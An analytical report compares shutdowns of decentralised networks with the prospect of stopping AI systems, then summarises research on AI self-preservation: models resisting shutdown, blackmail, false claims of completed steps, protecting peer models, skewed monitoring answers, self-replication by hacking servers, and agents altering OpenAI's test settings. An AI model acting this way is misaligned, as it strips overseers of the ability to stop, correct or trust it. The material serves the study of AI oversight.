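Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs never passed through the company's machines. But to find a song, a user had to search Napster's servers, which kept an index of who was online and what they were sharing.

Record companies sued Napster within months of its launch. In February 2001, a US appeals court found that Napster was probably liable for its users' copying, partly because it could have policed its index. A judge then ordered it to block the songs that the record companies listed. Napster took the service offline in July 2001 while it worked on its filters, and the judge told it to stay offline until the filters blocked every listed song. The service never reopened in its original form. Tens of millions of people still had the songs on their computers but could no longer find one another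 through Napster.

The programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in the same month. It breaks a file into pieces, which downloaders pass to one another. A small "torrent" file contains a checksum for each piece, so a user can take pieces from strangers and reject any that someone has altered. At first, users needed a server called a tracker to find one another. Since 2005, their programs have been able to find other users without a tracker by each storing a small part of a shared directory.

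People still need somewhere to find torrents, so authorities have gone after the websites that list them. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known one, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but it was back within days. A court convicted four of the people behind it in 2009, but the site was still running in December 2014, when another raid took it offline for about seven weeks. By then the site used links so short that a copy of its whole list took up about 90 megabytes, and anyone could put up a replacement.

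Gretzinger's claim that file sharing has "comprehensively defeated every attempt to suppress it" is nearly true of BitTorrent, though Napster was shut down. Model weights are files and can be shared the same way. In March 2023, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was giving only to approved researchers. Meta got some copies removed from websites but could not recall the rest.

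Even if authorities deleted nearly every copy of a model, it might soon spread again. Suppose ten copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro were left. The file takes 31 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so if every holder sent it to one new person at a time, the number of copies would double every 31 hours and pass 1,000 in about nine days. BitTorrent could be faster, because newcomers start sharing pieces before they have the whole file.

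### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a better comparison for the hardware side of AI, because it too needs specialised machines and a lot of electricity. Participants called miners compete to find a number that solves a puzzle. The winner adds the next block of payments to the blockchain and earns new bitcoins. The network's computing power, or hash rate, is the number of guesses all the miners make per second, counted in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses).

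China ordered its Bitcoin miners to stop in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point of the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, at 57 exahashes per second on 27 June. The network had lost about 70% of its computing power, but by 21 December the hash rate was back up to 194, almost its level before the ban. By February 2022 it had reached a record 248.

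The 70% figure probably exaggerates the fall. Nobody can count the machines, so analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, which depends partly on luck and varies from day to day. The Cambridge figures for the United States imply an average of about 120 exahashes per second over the whole of June.

Bitcoin miners restarted many of their machines outside China. Fortune (2021) reported in early September that the hash rate had risen by as much as 55% from its low in early July. The US share of mining was 22% in June 2021 and kept rising as the network recovered.

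| Country | Share of mining, August 2021 | Share of mining, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |

The miners were still subject to government action after they moved. In Kazakhstan, power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced them to suspend work, and the government then raised their taxes and began to crack down on unregistered operations. But one government's ban had little lasting effect on the network as long as other governments were willing to accept the machines.

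The effect within China is harder to judge. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) describes how the country's reported share of Bitcoin mining fell from 34.3% in June to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many miners never stopped and had hidden their locations behind foreign internet addresses. Some ran small, scattered sites on electricity from outside the public grid.

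Bitcoin mining has continued in China. The country had 14% of the world total in October 2025 by one estimate and 15% to 20% by another (Reuters, carried by Channels TV, 2025). That December, a widely shared post blamed a crackdown in Xinjiang for a fall in the network's computing power of about 100 exahashes per second, or 8%. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025), data from mining pools, which combine many miners' work, suggested that the crackdown accounted for only about 20 exahashes per second. The steepest falls were in pools that mainly serve North America. A government trying to shut down an AI network could also find it hard to tell whether it had succeeded.

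Bitcoin can also process as many payments with a tenth of its machines as with all of them, once its software adjusts. If half the miners leave, each puzzle takes twice as long to solve, but roughly every two weeks the software changes the difficulty to bring the average back to ten minutes. In July 2021 it made the puzzles about 28% easier, its largest cut ever. By contrast, an AI network that lost half its chips would take about twice as long to train a model, or could serve about half as many users.

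Low profits can shrink a network even when no government is attacking it. *Bitcoin Price Today* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's average hash rate was showing its first annual decline since the Chinese ban, as mining became less profitable. This supports the idea that blocking payments could weaken a network whose machines authorities cannot reach, though miners who can still make money will stay.

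### Bitcoin as a guide to how large an AI network could grow

Bitcoin's recovery matters for AI partly because of the network's size. Long puts its electricity use at seventy times that of the AI chips Meta planned to buy in 2024, and concludes from this that a network with the right incentives can be roughly a hundred times larger than the biggest centrally controlled pools of compute.

The comparison is badly out of date, and it favoured Bitcoin even in 2024. It measured every Bitcoin miner in the world against one company's purchases in a single year, and it left out the electricity used by the servers and cooling around the AI chips.

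Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power. It multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment in the building. Business Today (2026) reports a nearly identical total from Stanford, including 11.8 gigawatts for the chips alone. Bitcoin's power use has grown much more slowly. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* gives a preliminary Cambridge estimate of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, or about 22 gigawatts.

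| Comparison | Bitcoin | AI | Bitcoin ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin in 2022 and Meta's 350,000 chips | 17.1 GW | 0.24 GW | 71 |
| Bitcoin and all AI chips in late 2025, chips only | 21.7 GW | 11.8 GW | 1.8 |
| Bitcoin and all AI chips in late 2025, with cooling and the rest | 21.7 GW | 30 GW | 0.7 |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison of the two industries as a whole, though neither number is exact. Epoch AI assumes that every chip is running at full capacity, and the Bitcoin estimate relies largely on a survey of companies that together have a little over half the hash rate.

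However, Long's argument was about single owners. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it also uses a quarter of the power, it uses 7.5 gigawatts, and Bitcoin uses only about three times as much. The gap has probably narrowed since. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power data centres need has been doubling roughly every year, and Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

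None of Bitcoin's mining equipment can train a model. A mining chip has one calculation built into its circuits, so no software update could turn it into AI hardware. The calculation scrambles 80 bytes of data into a number, and the miner changes a few of the bytes and tries again until the number is low enough. Training needs chips that multiply huge tables of fractional numbers using floating-point arithmetic, which Long acknowledges mining doesn't use. It also needs fast links between machines and enough fast memory for the model's weights. Mining machines have neither, because miners can work separately and exchange very little.

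Bitcoin miners have buildings and grid connections, but only about 10% of those in the Cambridge survey had given any power to AI or similar computing, although more than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it. TheEnergyMag explains that Bitcoin machines can run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, while AI servers need better cooling, better networks and far more money. So a miner who has to leave the country can move the machines to a basic building elsewhere, but the owner of an AI data centre would have to leave much of the investment behind.

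### A network of hijacked computers

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers whose owners, unlike the people who run Bitcoin's machines, usually don't know they are taking part. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that appeared in 2011, infected between 500,000 and a million computers. Its operators used it to steal bank passwords and spread ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay.

Police can often stop a botnet by seizing the server that sends its commands. GameOver Zeus was harder to stop because the infected computers relayed commands to one another. If they lost contact, they could also check a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. Security researchers had attacked the network before, but its operators had regained control.

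In mid-2014, the FBI, police in more than ten countries and several security companies attacked all of these routes at once. They disrupted the links between the infected computers, redirected the computers to servers the authorities controlled, and blocked the fallback addresses. Police also seized servers in several countries. Within days, the criminals had lost control of the network.

After the operation, the malware stayed on each infected computer until the owner removed it. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, remained free in Russia, and a new version appeared within weeks, although it had to start infecting computers again. But the police had stopped the infected computers from working together, which was enough to stop most of the harm.

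The owners of computers infected with GameOver Zeus sided with the police because they gained nothing from the infection and could lose their savings. People would have much the same reason to oppose an AI agent that had copied itself onto their machines. But participants in a network like Long's would be earning money, so they would have reason to reconnect their machines.

### A program that nobody could change

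Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain and had no machines of its own. Many people deposit the same amount, and each can later withdraw that amount to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, after which no one, including the developers, could switch them off.

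The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. The website went down, GitHub removed the code, and the issuer of the digital currency USDC froze money held in the service's smart contracts. Use fell sharply, but the contracts kept working for anyone who reached them without the website.

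Many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks also began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. This delayed the transactions but couldn't keep them out. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 80% of blocks excluded these transactions, a user would wait five blocks on average, or about a minute. At 99%, the average wait would be about 20 minutes.

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The law behind the sanctions let the Treasury block foreign "property". The judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

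The ruling did not protect the program's developers. A Dutch court had sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges. Prosecutions like these may discourage other developers, but they can't change a contract already running.

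A decentralised AI network could use a smart contract as its coordinator, as Nous Research's Psyche does. If nobody could alter that contract, American sanctions against it might fail for the same reason, unless Congress changed the law. But the contract would only assign the work. The chips doing the work would be ordinary property, and a government could sanction or raid their owners.

### What made a shutdown more likely to succeed

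| Network | Central component | People within reach | Help from other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The index | A company in California | Not needed | Closed |
| BitTorrent | None, though websites help users find files | Some website operators | Some | Survived |
| Bitcoin mining in China | None | Large mining firms | None | Moved abroad or went underground |
| GameOver Zeus | Some servers and fallback addresses | Not the alleged leader | More than ten countries | Operators lost control |
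| Tornado Cash | None in the contracts | Developers | Some | Use fell, program survived |

Whether a shutdown worked depended most on whether the network had a central component. Napster's users relied on one index, so a court had to deal with only one company. Arrests alone were much less effective. The convictions in Sweden didn't stop BitTorrent, because its users could share files without the people who went to prison.

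International cooperation partly made up for the lack of a central target. GameOver Zeus was built to survive the loss of any one server, and police defeated it by acting in many places at once. China acted alone and over several weeks, which gave miners time to prepare to move. A government that wanted to shut down an AI network would do better to prepare quietly with other governments than to announce a ban and enforce it province by province.

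The authorities also did better when they only wanted to reduce the use of a network. Most people obey the law, or at least avoid inconvenience, so sanctions and blocked websites can drive away most users without destroying the network. Sanctions did this to Tornado Cash for a time. Reducing the use of an AI model would be enough only if the danger came from mass use.

These five cases may make decentralised networks look tougher than they are. BitTorrent and Bitcoin are famous because they survived. Many smaller networks have disappeared without being banned, because too few people joined.

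### How far the comparison holds for AI

A large AI network would be easier to stop than BitTorrent, because training a strong model takes scarce chips, while sharing files takes only an ordinary computer. The closest precedent is Bitcoin mining, but the United States has about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, while China had only 34% of mining in June 2021. If a network also had 72% of its computing power in the United States, and the government shut down 90% of that, the network would lose about 65% of its total. Owners would also find it harder to move their remaining US chips abroad than Bitcoin miners did, because the most advanced chips need an export licence for many destinations.

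Scarce chips can still be spread across many sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites, running or under construction, are equivalent to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Much of the rest must be in smaller buildings. A network at risk of US government action could also recruit mainly in other countries, much as miners moved abroad from China.

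Once a model's weights are public, BitTorrent is the better precedent, because authorities could reduce the model's use but would be very unlikely to find every copy.

AI also differs from these networks in a way that could make it harder to stop than any of them. BitTorrent's software could not detect that police had raided The Pirate Bay, and Bitcoin's would have adjusted its puzzles in the same way after a power cut. Any change that required judgement was made by people. Miners found new sites, and the criminals behind GameOver Zeus took weeks to write a new version. A capable AI system could detect a shutdown attempt and respond by itself, perhaps by renting new servers or changing its own software within hours. The authorities would then have to cut every route at once, as the police did in 2014, against a system that might act faster than they could.

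## Whether AI systems themselves resist being shut down

An AI agent's task can give it a reason to avoid shutdown, for example by moving to new servers in response to a police raid, even if it has no fear of death. An agent told to book a flight can't book it while it is off. In tests, some models act to avoid shutdown, though the newest ones mostly obey a direct order when they can check who sent it. Nearly all of these tests involve one agent and one operator, so they are only indirect evidence about networks with many owners.

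### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Where shutdown is permanent, avoiding it is on average the best policy for most goals, according to a proof by Alexander Turner and others cited in *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). As a simpler example, suppose an agent could end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being off for good. If we know nothing about its goal and treat each situation as equally likely to serve that goal best, the chance that it does best by staying on is 90%. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a shorter version of the argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

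The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this argument leaves out too much. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want, which would count against ignoring a shutdown order. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that people who use the argument to predict a catastrophe have to show that agents would resist shutdown even when staying on would cause the catastrophe, which would ruin most goals too. If he is right, agents still have a basic incentive to resist, but its strength depends on what else they have learned to value.

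### When an agent gains by leaving the switch alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would have an incentive to let its user keep an off switch. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

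Suppose an agent has found a cheap, non-refundable flight. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants the trip, in which case the booking would be worth $100, and a 40% chance that the user doesn't, in which case it would waste $100.

| What the agent does | User wants the trip (60%) | User doesn't (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once | +$100 | −$100 | +$20 |
| Switches itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |
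| Proposes the booking and waits | +$100 | $0, because the user switches it off | +$60 |

Waiting is worth $40 more than booking at once, because the user knows something the agent doesn't. An agent that was certain the user wanted the trip would gain nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the human is perfectly rational, an agent never does worse by leaving its off switch enabled, and does strictly better if it thinks its action could turn out well or badly.

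Real users make mistakes. If the user gave the wrong answer half the time, waiting would be worth only $10, and the agent would do better to disable the switch and book. The more confident the agent is about the trip, the fewer mistakes it takes to make waiting the worse choice. If it were 95% sure, booking at once would be worth $90, and a user who was wrong just 10% of the time would bring the value of waiting down to $85. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent is sometimes right not to defer to the user. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

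*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human first tells the agent something about their preferences. If the human isn't fully rational, only an agent that remains uncertain about those preferences will leave its off switch working. Developers might therefore want to build this uncertainty into their models, but it is not enough by itself, as the flight example shows.

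### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a way to ensure that an AI agent can be shut down even if it doesn't share its user's aims. He describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty is meeting all three requirements together, since an agent that did nothing would meet the first two.

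Suppose an agent values staying on at 100 and being off at 0, and thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its off button. If it doesn't interfere, its expected value is 50. If interfering would cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected value would rise to 90, so the agent would give up as much as 40 in value to interfere. An agent that valued being off more than staying on would instead try to get someone to press the button.

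Thornley proves three theorems along these lines. Under some ordinary-looking conditions, agents that prefer one outcome will act to bring it about, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Patient agents will also accept losses now to influence the shutdown button later, and the more patient they are, the greater the losses they will accept. This is a problem for developers because customers want agents that can carry out long projects, which require patience.

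Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on might be dangerous, and an agent that took this into account might prefer to be off. He makes a related criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that training puts no limits on how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad thinks training can limit this behaviour, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

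Thornley and colleagues have tried training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer lives. This works in simple games, but Thorstad argues that it makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would let it collect extra coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one trained to be neutral chooses at random whether to press it, even if the extra steps would make it far more productive.

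### Many owners who disagree

Each of these models has one agent, one switch and, in effect, one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of a second human to later work. Thornley assumes that all people want the same things, but admits this is false. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that work on shutdown problems typically assumes a single model of what people value. *Human Control* (2023) comes a little closer to describing a network, because it counts an AI system as shut down only when the system and all its subagents have stopped.

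The result of the off-switch game can fail to hold when an agent's owners disagree. Suppose ten people jointly own an agent that is supposed to serve them all equally. It proposes something that would earn nine of them $10 each and cost the tenth $30. The group would gain $60, but the tenth owner would press the switch. If any owner can stop the agent, pressing the switch doesn't show that the action is bad for the group, so the agent has a reason to disable it.

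A majority vote has the opposite fault, because it can approve an action that harms the group overall. If an action earned six owners $10 each and cost the other four $50 each, the group would lose $140, yet six of the ten would vote to let the agent proceed. The off-switch game works because the human's decision shows whether the action is good, but when the owners' interests differ, the decision mostly reflects who had the power to make it.

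If every owner runs a separate copy, each copy can obey its own owner perfectly and the network will still have no off switch. Solving Thornley's problem would therefore not solve Long's No-Off problem. It could even make the network harder for a government to shut down, because an obedient agent would help an owner who wanted to keep it running.

### Palisade's tests and their critics

The best-known experiments on real models come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

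When Palisade's researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. A clearer instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and a prompt that gave shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then wrote a clearer prompt and tested it on three models, and the resistance disappeared. The models still did not resist when the team added that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad infers that people should take care to give clear orders and explain them, but he sees little support for fears of a catastrophe. He notes that nothing in the test was dangerous, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from a single model.

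Both research groups explain the behaviour mainly by the unfinished task. This offers limited reassurance, because the theory predicts that an agent will stay on to finish its maths even if it has no survival instinct. The remedy depends on where the goal comes from. If an agent resists only because of the task in its instructions, a developer can add an instruction that overrides it. That would be less likely to work on an agent that had picked up the goal in training.

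Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the company's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Zhang and colleagues report that it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on this behaviour.

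### Whether the agent can tell who is asking

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, which tests models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a shutdown request at various points, and gave each of seven models the recording up to that point to see what it would do next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

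Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment in which the shutdown request arrived as plain text with no identified sender. They also planted shutdown requests in files that the agent read during its work, which it was supposed to ignore. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
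|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When shutdown requests carried no signature, Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones but obeyed only one fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem of obeying fake requests too readily. A model that can't check who sent a request has to risk one mistake or the other, and a saboteur could disrupt a network by exploiting a model that stops too readily.

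The signature check is hard to reconcile with full decentralisation, because whoever holds the key that signs the order is a coordinator whom a government could approach. A network could require signatures from many participants, as Buterin proposes for chips, but then an emergency order would have to wait until enough of them had signed. If each owner had a separate key, the agents could verify every request and still be right to ignore everyone except their own owner.

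A verified order didn't always work either. In the recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' replies gave unfinished work as the reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that they tested only whether a model obeys a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator not to make one would have passed. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions.

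### When the agent makes the decision

Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates in November 2026. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated user gives an agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. The agent learns from its tools what it would lose by making the right decision, and the user then leaves it to act. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the user needed in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases that outcome never happened.

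The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. These figures are not comparable with those of Biyani and colleagues, who gave models a plain order to stop. Zhang and colleagues also count some mild behaviour. In 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases, the model handed the decision back to the user, which many people would consider sensible.

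Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. When asked to accept shutdown, the case most earlier research had studied, they resisted at a rate near the middle of the range. A government that wants to weaken a system without shutting it down might therefore meet more resistance if it orders the system to give up some of its chips than if it orders it to stop.

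Of the agents that resisted, 37% explained their resistance by mentioning what would happen to themselves, 30% the work they were doing, and 19% other people. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent may have been protecting the patients, but a government trying to stop it would face the same delay whatever the agent's motive.

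Reading the conversation is a poor way to check whether an agent has obeyed. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have done something it hadn't. An operator would need an independent record of what each agent did, which is easier to keep for machines in one building than for machines owned by many strangers.

Agents blocked the outcome less often when it would happen without any action from them. In the main scenarios, where agents had to carry out the step themselves, they resisted in 30% of episodes and blocked the outcome in 82% of those. When the step was already scheduled, they resisted slightly more often, in 35% of episodes, but mostly by objecting, and they blocked the outcome in fewer than half of those. This favours designs such as Petrie's chip, which stops by itself unless someone renews its licence.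 Such a chip needs no cooperation from the model, though an agent might still try to obtain a licence.

The evidence is limited because one model played every simulated user, and the user stayed silent after handing over the decision, when a real user would probably complain. Some models wrote that they were in a test but held on anyway, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that awareness of the test explains much of the behaviour.

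### Whether models protect one another

A network of agents would be harder to stop if the agents protected one another as well as themselves. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that some agents protect other agents they have orders to shut down. Zhang and colleagues included similar cases where the other agent was a subagent or another copy of the same model. In 70% of the instances where agents resisted in these scenarios, they intervened directly to keep the other agent running, rather than arguing or stalling.

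Lynch and colleagues found models protecting other models from retraining. They gave various models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an unethical instruction, such as helping with mass surveillance, and asked whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was clearly no, but the prompt included a warning that an honest answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When the warning applied to the wrong answer instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%.

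Models from other companies gave the wrong answer in 1% to 14% of cases. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking developers by these figures, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then often declined to answer.

This experiment did not involve shutdown, but it bears on whether models can be trusted to monitor large systems. People can't read the logs of thousands of agents, so they use models to do it. If a monitoring model distorts its answers to avoid certain consequences, an operator might not learn that a shutdown was necessary. Using monitors from a different developer would probably help, since the bias in this experiment was much weaker in models outside the Claude family.

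### Whether a model could set itself up elsewhere

An AI agent can keep running after its operator cuts it off only if it has somewhere else to run. RepliBench, a benchmark published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, copying the model to a new machine, and keeping it running there. Models at the time could do many of the tasks involved but not the whole process. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models did fairly well at setting up rented machines, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

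*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable server, install a working copy of the model there, and have that copy repeat the process. The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents after a single prompt, with no further human help.

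The targets were machines with known weaknesses, and a real company's servers would often be better defended. A test like this also doesn't show that a copy could last for months while people looked for it. But a model that takes over somebody else's machine doesn't have to pay rent or pass an identity check, so it avoids some of the stages where earlier models had failed.

Small models can move between computers much more easily than large ones. At four bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights would take under half an hour to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take more than a day, and the receiving system would need about 18 H100s just to hold the weights. A closed model such as Claude would also have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards.

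*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed what could happen if capable AI agents earned money, acquired more chips and used them to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large, and thought that authorities would struggle to shut it down if it was scattered over many hidden sites. No such population was known to exist.

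A population of self-copying AI systems would grow only if the copies spread faster than people removed them. Suppose each copy makes one more every day, and defenders then remove 40% of the total. The population would grow by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 a day, so 100 copies would become 1,000 in about 13 days. If defenders removed 60% instead, the population would shrink by a fifth each day, and 1,000 copies would be down to one in about a month. Defenders would need to find every copy of a downloaded file at once, but here they could remove copies gradually, as long as they continued until none were left.

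### 1,200 agents with one owner

The closest thing to a real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been communicating with one another joined the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. METR did not find that they were trying to avoid shutdown.

OpenAI could have shut its agents down, but it didn't know what they were doing, so Hugging Face's defenders had to end the intrusion by protecting their own systems. Detecting the problem is the first step in responding to it, and that step failed at one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world.

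Some agents could also reach OpenAI's own controls. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes the company's account that on 19 July five agents built on others' work to run commands on its research computers and change the test's settings. An owner's off switch is less dependable if agents can get into the machines that operate it.

The case for concentration remains fairly strong after this attack. Once investigators had traced it, they had one company to question, one set of records to examine and one owner who could switch everything off. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 people, tracing one agent would have led to only one of the owners. Hugging Face's defence, however, would have worked just as well against a decentralised network, because it didn't depend on knowing who owned the agents.

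### If a system can move

Almost none of this evidence comes from decentralised systems. Palisade, Biyani and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested agents run by a single operator, and OpenAI's agents had one owner. The experiment with unsigned requests comes closest, since participants in a decentralised network may be unable to agree on whose orders count. The self-replication test shows that a model can end up on many machines, but the researchers controlled all of them.

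Nobody seems to have tested how AI agents behave when their legitimate owners disagree about shutting them down. Researchers could test this with little effort by giving two simulated owners separate keys, then having one order a shutdown while the other orders the agent to continue. For now, predictions about how a decentralised network of agents would respond rest mainly on theory.

Where a system starts matters less if it can move. If a small open-weight model can copy itself in half an hour, starting in one building makes it barely easier to stop, unless somebody notices within that time. Switching off the original could leave copies running on machines whose owners don't know about them. Those owners would at least want the copies gone, as the victims of GameOver Zeus did, whereas people who built an agent to run without an operator might restart it.

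Concentration still makes it harder for the largest models to copy themselves to other machines. The weights start on the servers of a company that can limit how much data leaves them, and a copy needs a group of fast chips, most of which are in data centres. The companies that own those chips charge for them by the hour, so they have good reason to notice if someone uses eighteen of them without paying.
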